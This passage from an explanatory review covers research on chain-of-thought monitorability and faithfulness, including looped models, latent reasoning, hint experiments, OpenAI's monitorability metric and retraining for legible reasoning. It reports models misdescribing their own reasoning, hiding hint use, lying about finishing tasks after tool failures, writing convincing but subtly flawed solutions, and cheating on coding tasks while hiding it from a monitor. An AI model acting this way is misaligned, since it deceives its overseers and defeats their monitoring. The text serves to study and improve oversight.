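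If a total first appears at layer 30 of 32, only two later layers can use it, a restriction that Wang, Cai and colleagues described. Looping loosens this restriction. If the model runs its layers twice, 34 later layers can use the total, so the model may be able to leave it out of its text.

More loops do not always help, though. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable.

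Just before Astra's release in September 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that the model uses recurrent depth. Pachocki replied on X that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Fortune (2026) reports that he did expect the chain of thought to become harder to monitor, but for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture, and that he promised more details about Astra's design.

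Raschka considers looping highly likely but points out that this reply does not confirm it, since a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit. *Astra is hard to monitor* treats it as settled that Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth, and says OpenAI considers the effect on monitorability more than zero but not major. The post quotes Tomek Korbak, lead author of the 2025 position paper and then an OpenAI researcher, who attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to architecture.

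Pachocki's figure rules out the most worrying designs, in which a model could reason in vectors for hundreds of passes. But a factor of two is not trivial, because doubling the depth by looping would match years of growth at the usual pace, according to Redwood Research. Redwood considers the cause of Astra's lower monitorability unclear, but finds the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant part of the cause. OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought.

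The post argues, against OpenAI's explanation, that a 30-minute horizon is too far above the earlier trend to come from general ability alone. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because contamination or a change in training data could have produced part of the jump. OpenAI could separate the causes by training two smaller models on the same data with the same amount of computation, one looped and one not, and comparing their horizons.

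### Models that reason in vectors

Coconut and CODI are experimental methods in which a model writes down none of its intermediate reasoning. After reading a question, the model feeds the vector from its last layer back in as the next input, without choosing a word. It repeats this a fixed number of times and then writes its answer. If a representation gap were common, these models should show it, because nothing forces their intermediate steps into language.

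Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested both methods on GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model, using six vector steps per question. For comparison, they trained one version of the model to reason in words and another to answer immediately. The tasks were school math problems and two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, about which categories a thing belongs to. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

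| Method | School mathematics | PrOntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 41.6 | 99.3 | 74.2 |
| Immediate answer | 16.8 | 87.9 | 76.0 |
| Coconut | 33.1 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| CODI | 42.2 | 95.1 | 81.6 |

In mathematics, skipping words reduced the number of tokens but did not improve the reasoning. CODI did about as well as the model that wrote out its steps, using 12 tokens per problem instead of 31. Coconut did clearly worse than the model that wrote out its steps.

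Coconut's large gain on ProsQA may not come from reasoning in vectors instead of words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the vector steps short and made the models answer early. On the logic puzzles, the models could often give the same answers with no vector steps. The puzzles may be too easy to need them, or the benefit may come from how Coconut trains the model. The second explanation fits ProsQA better, because the model trained to answer immediately reached only 76%.

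In mathematics, however, the models did need their vector steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe compared each vector with the model's vocabulary, as the logit lens does, and searched the top-ranked tokens for the expected steps. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to do a crossword and 5 to do a sudoku, and the model must work out how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus took. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70, and 30, 40 and 70 appeared among the top tokens.

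The search recovered the full expected working in 71 to 93% of cases where the model's answer was right, counting numbers that appeared in the question, and in 24 to 36% of cases where it was wrong. So although these models didn't have to use words, they mostly seem to have taken steps that a pupil could write down.

The method can find only the working it was designed to detect. Where it doesn't find that working, the model may have solved the problem in another ordinary way, or in a way that has no good description, and the search can't distinguish between the two. A simple explanation for the low rate among wrong answers is that a model that made a mistake would not have followed the correct working to the end.

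Reading vectors this way may also get harder as models change. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite Lu and colleagues, who found that comparing a looped model's internal states with the vocabulary became less meaningful at greater depth. In theory, a vector can also hold several paths through a puzzle at once, which a single line of text can't do. So far, most models that reason in vectors have not done better than models that reason in words.

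The main reason for caution is that these models learned from written reasoning. Coconut starts with a model that reasons in words and replaces its written steps with vectors a few at a time. CODI trains its vector reasoning to match a version that writes out its steps. Both therefore learn human methods, so it is unsurprising that their vectors contain the numbers a teacher would expect. A stronger test of the representation gap would be to train a model by rewarding only correct answers, with no written solutions to imitate, and then check whether people could still describe its steps.

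## Checking whether stated reasoning is faithful

A model that writes out its steps can still give a false account of how it reached its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined several such cases in a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke its internal states into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and mapped how the features affected one another. They then suppressed some of the features to check the map.

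One problem required cos(23423), which the model can't compute on its own. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the map showed no sign of a calculation, so it was probably guessing. In another version, the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's figure, the model's reasoning changed to match it. In a similar problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model did calculate the root of 64, whatever answer the user suggested.

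### Four combinations

All of this reasoning was easy to read, but the square root example was faithful and the imaginary calculator example was not.

Text can also be both illegible and unfaithful. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's monitorability tests, Guan, Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its chains of thought became much shorter, and some became single filler words such as "Weasel". The researchers thought these words were unlikely to be a hidden code but could not rule it out. If there was no code, the text did not describe how the model reached its decisions.

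Text could be faithful but illegible, though no confirmed example exists. Guan and colleagues point out that a faithful chain of thought in French is no use to a monitor that can't read French. Translating it would make it legible without changing how faithful it is.

The card-puzzle notes that Claude Haiku 4.5 was able to expand are a good candidate, but nobody has published a trace of the internal states behind them. Guan and colleagues give another, a confusing passage in which a model seems to use the Chinese remainder theorem without naming it. The problem had few known solutions and its answer was hard to guess, so the model probably did use one of the expected theorems.

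### How a model adds 36 and 59

The same Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered "95". Two sets of features had worked in parallel. One estimated the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave a result near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

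The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in text that wasn't about arithmetic, when the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. The feature therefore affects the last digit of the predicted year.

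The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But the map for this conversation showed the same parallel features as before.

The model gave a false account even though its method can be described in plain English: "I estimated that the sum was about 92 and worked out that it ended in 5, so it had to be 95." The method uses only concepts that people already have. A full list of how strongly each feature responds to each pair of numbers would be very long, but someone asking how the model got 95 wouldn't need it. A model can therefore misdescribe its reasoning even when a true description would be short, so an unfaithful explanation is not evidence of a representation gap.

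The content of the false account came from imitation. The model learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, but it learned to do sums by a different process, and nothing in training required the two to agree. Lack of access could explain why the model did not correct itself, if the features that did the sum could not influence the words of the explanation. Imitation and lack of access could both be true, and the map does not distinguish between them. In the J-space experiments, a model that was silently tracking line length could report it when asked, so models have access to some of the information they use.

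Researchers could test this by offering the model several descriptions of how it adds, including the true one, and then suppressing its last-digit features so that it had to add in another way. If its choice of description changed to match the new method, the model would have some access to its method and would normally be imitating people out of habit. If it always chose carrying, it would more likely lack access, though a strong habit could produce the same result.

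In this example, the model also gave its explanation after answering. If it had written out the carrying first and used those steps to reach 95, the same explanation would have been faithful.

### Hint experiments

Tracing how a model computes even a short sum takes a lot of work, so most research tests faithfulness without examining the model's internals. Researchers add something to a question that changes the model's answer, then check whether its stated reasoning mentions what they added.

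Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, before today's reasoning models existed. They added biases to their prompts, such as an answer suggested by an expert or a pattern in the position of the right answers. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations did not mention the bias. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the logic as comparing similar cases that have roughly the same explanation but different answers. Something other than the written explanation must then have caused the difference.

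Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran one of the newest and largest versions of the experiment, on 12 reasoning models with public weights. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Young used 498 questions, including GPQA's hardest science questions.
2. Choose a wrong option at random and ask again, with a hint that points to it.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted option.
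4. Have a grader, here Claude Sonnet 4, decide whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint as a reason for the answer.

The faithfulness rate is the share of answer switches in which the model acknowledged the hint. DeepSeek's R1 switched its answer 1,193 times and acknowledged the hint in about 892 of those cases, a rate of 74.8%.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) had found much lower rates with the same six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

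Young suggests that R1's rate rose from 39% to 74.8% because the new hints were more explicit, the grader accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and the hosted model may have changed. The two figures therefore don't show that R1 became more faithful. Comparisons within Young's study are safer. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with little relation to the size of the model. They also depended on the hint:

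| Hint | What the model was told about the wrong option | Switches acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes it is right | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question list it as the answer | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects it | 77.7% |
| Unethical information | It came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

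The sixth kind of hint moved the wrong option to the top of the list. Young left this hint out of this comparison because it caused few switches and added no text that a model could mention.

A cruder keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this as a sign that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement in their answers. A simpler explanation is that the answer to a multiple-choice question is usually short, and nobody asked what had influenced it. Either way, a final answer that doesn't mention a hint is poor evidence that the chain of thought didn't mention it.

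Hint experiments can also misjudge a model when the hint had no effect. A model that gives two answers similar probabilities may switch between them by chance, and if it lands on the hinted one without mentioning the hint, the experiment counts it as unfaithful. Repeating the question several times without the hint would show how often the model switches to that answer by chance.

A model could also score perfectly by mentioning every cue, even those it didn't use. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) therefore also measured what share of a model's mentions came with a switched answer. For one type of cue, R1 mentioned the cue in 59% of its switched answers, and 63% of its mentions came with a switch. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not trained as a reasoning model, the figures were 7% and 13%. So R1's higher rate is not just a result of mentioning cues indiscriminately.

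### Omitting a cause and misreporting it

Critics object that leaving out a cause is different from misreporting it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that any short account of a computation spread across a whole network has to be selective. On this view, a chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

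They tested this with three small models by having each model attempt the same question many times. If n attempts switch to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen attempts mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If two out of ten attempts mention the hint, the score is 20% for one attempt and 78% for five. With the hint about a professor, Gemma-3-4B reached almost 90% at 16 attempts, though the other two models stayed below 50%. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares.

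Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence that the stated reasoning is incomplete rather than unfaithful, arguing that more attempts would not produce more mentions of the hint if the model were unfaithful. This is not very convincing, because a model that mentions a hint in 13% of attempts will mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 90% of the time. Someone who reads a single chain of thought will usually see no mention of the hint.

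Zaman and Srivastava's stronger argument is that a hint can change what the model writes, and that text can then change the answer without ever mentioning the hint. They found that chains of thought that did not mention the hint could still carry part of its influence to the answer. They claim only that omitting the hint does not prove a chain of thought unfaithful, not that all chains of thought are faithful.

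These results suggest two senses of faithfulness. A chain of thought is causally faithful if the model uses it to reach the answer, and informationally faithful if a reader can learn from it what influenced the answer. Suppose the model grading the headteacher's daughter writes a generous assessment without mentioning who she is, and bases its grade on that assessment. The assessment is causally faithful but not informationally faithful, because a reader would not learn about the favouritism.

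*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) represents faithfulness in the causal sense as a path from prompt to chain of thought to answer. An unfaithful model can also go directly from the prompt to the answer. The chain of thought may match the answer perfectly without having caused it, and one that the model needs may still leave out something important from the prompt. The paper therefore requires a faithful chain of thought to be sufficient for the answer, necessary for it, and complete.

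This gives a reply to the critics' objection. If a hint changes the answer while the text stays almost the same, the hint's influence cannot have come through the text. A list of reasons also implies that those reasons decided the answer. "The thesis is clear, so this is an A" misleads the reader if the pupil's family connection raised the grade. Leaving out a small multiplication doesn't mislead in this way. A useful test is whether knowing the omitted fact would change what a reader expects the model to do in a similar case.

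### OpenAI's measure of monitorability

Guan and colleagues avoid the dispute about faithfulness by asking only whether a monitor can predict something about the model's behaviour. Their score is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. The monitor's score is the product of the two. Suppose a monitor checks 200 graded essays, 40 of which involve favouritism. It flags 36 of the 40, a rate of 0.9, and clears 128 of the other 160, a rate of 0.8, so its score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags nothing would be right on 80% of the essays but would score zero, as would one that flags everything. Deciding each essay by a coin flip would score 0.25 on average.

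When a prompt includes a hint, the researchers often can't tell whether the hint caused a particular answer. Suppose a model without the hint guesses among four options, so it chooses the hinted one 25% of the time. With the hint, the model follows it 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it chooses the hinted option in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85% of cases. The hint raised the rate by 60 points, so it must account for at least 60/85, or 71%, of the matching answers. A monitor that flags 71% of them gets the maximum true-positive score. But the hint caused 80/85, or 94%, of them, so this monitor could miss a quarter of the real cases and still get the maximum score. The measure is most accurate when the model rarely gives the hinted answer without the hint.

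OpenAI's other evaluations use problems that can be solved only with certain theorems, and tasks where the outcome shows what the model did. For example, if a coding task is impossible but the model's code passes the tests, the model must have cheated.

The results, from December 2025, were fairly encouraging. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers, and longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Two large reinforcement-learning runs did not materially reduce the scores.

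But OpenAI found very low monitorability when it tested whether models judging real-life disputes sided with the user. Some models also lied about completing tasks after their tools had failed, and their reasoning showed no sign of the lie. A model can tell such a lie with little planning, so it doesn't need to write about it first. Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint, improved the monitorability scores. Most of the improvement came from the model's new chain of thought rather than its reply.

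A worrying drop during training in the score for detecting deliberate underperformance turned out to come from a flaw in the method. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that the model had largely stopped underperforming, so the score mostly reflected chance differences. They now use some of the model's attempts to choose questions where the intervention has a clear effect, and calculate the score from the remaining attempts.

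All the monitors in the original study were OpenAI models, which might be better at interpreting the quirks of other OpenAI models. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra and the decline that the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) used the same measure to follow two small models through training with verifiable rewards. Training on tasks with explicit instructions raised monitorability most. Qwen3-4B's best score was 0.542 without such tasks and 0.639 when they came after the other training. Better reasoning did not reliably increase monitorability. The gains coincided with less varied output and more attention to the prompt. They did not seem to come from the answer depending more on the written reasoning, so a chain of thought can become more informative to a monitor without having more influence on the answer.

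### Incomplete but informative text

Text can leave out steps and still contain what a reader needs to know. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model doing a long multiplication skips the step 2 × 2 = 4. Anyone who knows this fact can still follow the text, even though it is an incomplete record of the model's computation.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this on a larger scale in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers and hard to guess, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from a line that stated the answer to puzzles that the models could solve only by writing out their reasoning.

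METR scored faithfulness by two standards. The strict standard required the model to acknowledge using the clue. The relaxed standard also accepted a chain of thought that showed every major step from the clue to the answer. In one of METR's invented examples, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model claims it dreamed that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. This fails the strict standard because the model cites a made-up dream instead of the clue, but it passes the relaxed one because it shows all the arithmetic.

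The models were often unfaithful by the strict standard, but METR found only three possibly unfaithful cases by the relaxed standard among 21,272 attempts where using the clue required written reasoning. The low number supports the argument that models have to write out long calculations.

METR then gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had used a clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the cases where a clue was used and correctly found no clue use in 96.2% of the others, which gives a g-mean² of 0.993 × 0.962 = 0.955. It still detected about 99% of cases when the clue was easy enough to use without any written reasoning. So the text was usually enough to reveal that the model had used a clue, even when it did not state this.

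The task may have been easier than real monitoring, because a correct answer to a very hard problem is suspicious when no valid derivation supports it. A biased essay grade can come with a good argument. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because the models otherwise tended to ignore them.

A high score can also be less useful than it looks when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a monitor with METR's rates checks 100,000 tasks, and the model misbehaves in 100 of them. The monitor would catch about 99 of these but also flag about 3,800 harmless tasks, so only one alarm in 39 would be real. The g-mean² would still be 0.955, because it does not depend on how common misbehaviour is. That makes the score good for comparing models, but anyone planning to use a monitor also needs to know how many false alarms to expect.

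### When the grader cannot read the text

Faithfulness scores depend on the grader as well as the model. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three graders to the same 10,276 switched answers. A keyword search found acknowledgements in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models to check the cases without a keyword match raised the figure to 82.6%. The third grader, Claude Sonnet 4, found acknowledgements in 69.7%. The ranking of the models also changed with the grader. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the keyword search plus panel but seventh under Claude.

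The results differed most for the hint about a professor, where the keyword search and panel found acknowledgements in 97.3% of cases and Claude found them in 53.9%. The two methods were largely measuring different things, since a keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the text treated the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

Illegible text adds another source of error. Suppose a chain of thought contains the line "prof vantage B, go", where "vantage" means "opinion". The line acknowledges the hint that a professor thinks the answer is B, but a search for "professor" would miss it, and a language model used as a grader might dismiss it as noise. The text would then be graded unfaithful when it was only hard to read. A grader could also make the opposite error by reading an acknowledgement into meaningless words.

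To measure these errors, researchers can test the grader on odd text whose content they know. They start with readable chains of thought, some that clearly acknowledge a hint and some that clearly don't. They rewrite these in the model's odd style without changing the content, and a second person checks the result. They mix the rewritten texts with real ones so that the grader can't tell them apart. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* describes a related check, in which researchers tested their grading program on chains of thought they had deliberately degraded.

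The readable originals should include some that mention the hint without relying on it. Guan and colleagues wrote such cases by hand to check that their monitor wasn't just flagging any response that mentioned the hint and gave a matching answer. The monitor rarely flagged these cases.

Let s be the share of real acknowledgements that the grader finds in the rewritten texts, and e the share of texts without one where it wrongly reports one. If it reports acknowledgements in a share r of the real odd texts, the corrected estimate is

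f = (r − e) / (s − e)

Suppose the grader reports acknowledgements in 30% of the real texts, and e is 5%. If the grader finds 95% of the acknowledgements in the rewritten texts, the corrected rate is 0.25/0.90, or about 28%. If it finds only 50%, the corrected rate is 0.25/0.45, or about 56%. Two models could therefore get the same raw score even if one is twice as faithful as the other but harder to read.

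The correction works only if the rewritten texts are about as hard to read as the real ones. Such texts are hard to produce for a model like o3, whose odd words change their meaning with context. If the rewritten texts are easier to read than the real ones, the model will look less faithful than it is. If s is barely higher than e, the grader can hardly read the style, and the formula gives very unstable results. Researchers then need a better reader, such as someone who has spent weeks reading the model's text, before they can measure the model's faithfulness.

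## Retraining for readability, and what the result shows

A developer whose model writes text that people can't follow can train it further to write plainly. This also tests why the text was hard to follow. If the retrained model solves as many problems as before and its text includes as much information, the original text was hard to follow because it was poorly written. If the model solves fewer problems or leaves information out, the odd wording may have helped it solve problems, or plain words may not express its concepts well.

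The improvement from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 looks like a success of this kind, though nobody has checked whether the newer model's answers contain as much information. Even a careful check would leave some doubt, because training can change what a model computes as well as how it writes.

### What else retraining can change

Suppose the coding model that wrote "marinade path unaffected" learns to write "the slower backup route still works". It may be expressing the same concept in clearer words, or it may have replaced that concept with a more ordinary way of dividing up the program. If it replaced the concept, the new sentence doesn't show whether anyone could have expressed the old one plainly.

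*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes revelation from replacement. In revelation, the model behaves as before, but its chain of thought now shows its strategy. In replacement, both its reasoning and its behavior change. Only revelation would show that the original reasoning could have been written plainly.

The model may also learn to write a clear account that has nothing to do with its computation, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1. A reward for clear explanations would favour such an account, and a grader who reads only the text can't tell that it is false.

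A fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the model may have had too little practice with its new style, or the extra training may have caused damage unrelated to style. Researchers can check for such damage by giving a second copy of the model the same extra training without the reward for readability.

Researchers can also give the original model the retrained model's plain chain of thought, with any statement of the final answer removed, and ask it to finish the problem. Suppose the original model gets 70% of problems right with its own odd text, 40% with no text and 69% with the plain text. A model with the old concepts can then solve the problems from plain words, which is good evidence that the odd text was hard to follow because it was poorly written.

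If the original model scores 45% with the plain text and the retrained model scores 70%, the researchers should also test the retrained model without the text. If it still scores 69%, the text adds almost nothing. If it drops to 40%, it relies on the text but uses it in a way the original model can't, perhaps because its concepts have changed or because the words have acquired a meaning specific to the retrained model.

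### Four ways to get plainer text

Retraining is expensive, and a developer has cheaper options to try first. They also differ in what they show about the cause.

| Remedy | Cost | Typical failure | What success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | A few extra tokens per request | The model ignores it or leaves out the difficult parts | Poor writing, if the content is intact, because the model itself has not changed |
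| Second model that rewrites the text | Another model call and a delay for each reply | A fluent rewrite that changes the meaning | Poor writing, if an informed reader confirms that the content is intact |
| Reward for readable final answers | A training run with people or models as graders | Convincing wrong answers, or lower accuracy | Probably poor writing, but the model's concepts may have changed |
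| Reward applied to the chain of thought | A training run, and possibly the loss of the chain of thought as evidence | The text stops mentioning whatever the grader dislikes | Little, unless a separate test shows that the model uses the text |

To make final answers easier to follow, the natural first step is an instruction such as "explain this to someone who has not seen the session." Such instructions work much less well on the chain of thought. OpenAI now measures how well its models can control their reasoning text on request, beginning with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Reasoning models almost universally fail at this, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, and OpenAI does not yet know why. So if a model keeps writing "vantage" in its chain of thought after being told to use plain words, that is not evidence that it lacks a plain word, because it may just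 be unable to follow the instruction.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to be the exception. According to Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, it had stronger control over its chain of thought than any other model as of October. Instructions might work better on such a model. But a model that can write its reasoning plainly when asked can presumably also leave things out when asked, which is why OpenAI treats poor control as good news for monitoring.

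A rewriting model avoids this problem because it leaves the original chain of thought unchanged and available for inspection. Claude Haiku 4.5's expansion of the card-puzzle notes shows that a smaller model can sometimes do the rewriting. However, the rewriter needs the original model's context, and it may remove doubts and false starts that a reader would want to see.

In a more ambitious version, the second model paraphrases each sentence of the chain of thought as the first model writes it, and the first model has to continue from the paraphrase. This is slow, but it also tests whether the first model can reason using only plain wording.

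Rewarding a model for readable answers goes further because it changes the model itself. Kernion's account of Claude's training suggests that the effect of these rewards depends on whether the intended reader is a person or another model.

### Training a model to satisfy a weaker checker

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested this kind of reward in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), before today's reasoning models existed. They used GPT-4-family models and school mathematics problems.

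Researchers first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer as it began solving each problem in several ways, and later they became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid. They judged the model's early solutions reliably, but were slower and less accurate with those it wrote after more training.

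This part of the experiment is good evidence about what can make text hard to follow. Drift is the best explanation because the reward depended only on the answer. A representation gap is very unlikely because school mathematics has plain explanations, and compression is unlikely because the solutions got longer.

The researchers then trained two models together. The verifier, a much smaller model, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The prover wrote solutions and was instructed to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In both roles it was supposed to convince the verifier, using correct solutions when helpful and incorrect ones when sneaky.

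The reward depended on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role:

- V′, if V′ is positive and the solution suits the role
- −V′, if V′ is positive and the solution does not suit the role
- −1, if V′ is zero or negative

With V′ = 0.8, the helpful prover's reward is 0.8 for a correct solution and −0.8 for an incorrect one. The sneaky prover's rewards are reversed. In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, so it learned to catch the tricks that had worked before.

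By the end, the contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they had judged the original model's. The prover solved substantially more problems than the original model, but fewer than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax.

The tax does not prove that the unintelligible text helped the model reach correct answers. The same network had to play both the helpful and the sneaky prover, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning to be sneaky made the helpful prover less accurate. Accuracy also improved over successive rounds, so more training might have reduced the tax. Most importantly, the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation. They suggest letting the model reason in any form first and then write a proof for the reader. Reasoning models already separate the two steps,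 so making their answers readable may reduce their accuracy less.

The size of the verifier also mattered. The method worked when the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size, but training became unstable when it was a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to judge. Poorly chosen settings could explain some of this, but the last result is what we would expect from audience mismatch, because training with a verifier as capable as the prover puts little pressure on the prover to write solutions that weaker readers can follow.

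The sneaky prover shows the main danger of rewarding text for being convincing. In later rounds, its wrong solutions were mostly sound except for a small flaw, such as an equation that did not match the problem statement. In a pilot study with design flaws, the contractors caught fewer of these errors as training went on. The method also does not test how the prover found its answer, so a solution can be easy to check without being a faithful account of the model's reasoning.

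### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Anwar and colleagues looked for a reward that does not depend on how the chain of thought looks to a grader. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Their objective is

I(O; Z | X)

or how much the chain of thought Z reveals about the output O beyond what the prompt X already reveals. General remarks that could come before any answer contribute nothing.

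To estimate it, they have the model make n attempts at the same prompt x. Attempt i has a chain of thought zᵢ and an output oᵢ, and earns the reward

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in the output. The first term measures how likely the output is after its own chain of thought. The second measures how likely it is on average after all n chains.

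Suppose one of four attempts has a ten-token output. That output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought, and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the other three. The average is 0.25, so the reward is log(0.8/0.25)/10, or about 0.116. If the output were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be zero.

A model could use a code, such as writing "weasel" before answering B and "marinade" before answering C. The model could then predict the answer perfectly from the chain of thought, but a reader would learn nothing from it. To discourage this, a second part of the objective penalises changes in which outputs follow a given chain of thought, compared with the model before retraining. That model had no tendency to answer B after "weasel", so creating the link is penalised. A limit, ε (epsilon), sets how much change the training allows.

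The training also gives equal rewards to the most informative quarter of attempts, to focus on improving the rest. It uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

The penalty can keep text hard to read because it preserves the meanings words already have in the starting model. If "vantage" has a settled but odd meaning there, the objective does not train the model to replace it with an ordinary word. The method therefore seems better suited to restoring missing steps than to correcting drift in word meanings.

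To test the new objective on missing reasoning steps, the researchers trained gpt-oss-120b on GPQA's science questions for 200 training steps with a penalty on length, then retrained it with the new objective at ε = 1. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, and the monitorability score was the square root of the product of the two ratings. The table also gives results for MMLU-Pro (a broad set of exam questions) and AIME (a mathematics competition).

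| Questions | Score before compression | Score after compression | Share of loss recovered | Share of token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 3.794 | 3.480 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.872 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.628 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

On GPQA, the average chain of thought shrank from 71 sentences to 24 under compression and grew back to 35 after retraining. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro and AIME stayed the same or improved. So the model could put much of what it had left out back into ordinary language with a modest increase in length, as we would expect if the text was hard to follow because it was compressed.

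However, the loss of readability was small to begin with. On GPQA, retraining raised the score from 3.48 to about 3.66 out of 4, so the text was fairly readable throughout, and much more readable than o3's. No human readers rated it. Readability recovered less on AIME, but neither stage of training included AIME problems, so the habit of writing readably may have carried over less well there. Mathematical reasoning might also be harder to put in plain words.

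Anwar and colleagues also checked whether retraining gave the chain of thought more influence on the answer. They measured the share of chains containing at least one passage that changed the probability of the final answer by at least ten percentage points. In the compressed model, this share rose from 37.4% to 41.9% after retraining, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely.

Such results reveal little about the original text because retraining can also change the model's behavior, as another of their experiments shows. They started with a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had learned in training to cheat on programming tasks and hide the cheating from a monitor. Retraining cut its rate of cheating from 86.3% to 26.6% and raised its rate of correct programs from 11.2% to 48.6%. The monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheats, up from 1.4%, with few extra false alarms.

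The researchers then had one version of the model write programs from the other version's chains of thought. Most of the gain in correct programs came from the retrained model's chains of thought, which the old model could already turn into correct programs. This suggests that the retrained model had mainly learned to reason its way to honest solutions, rather than to translate its old, evasive reasoning into plain English.

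Training can also change the model's internal states. Anwar and colleagues trained a probe to predict, from a small DeepSeek model's internal state, whether its response to a harmful request from the HarmBench set would be safe. The probe's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe cases, rose from 71.4% to 80.2% after retraining. Some of this increase could come from the new text the model was processing, but either way, a decoder applied to the retrained model would receive different states than before.

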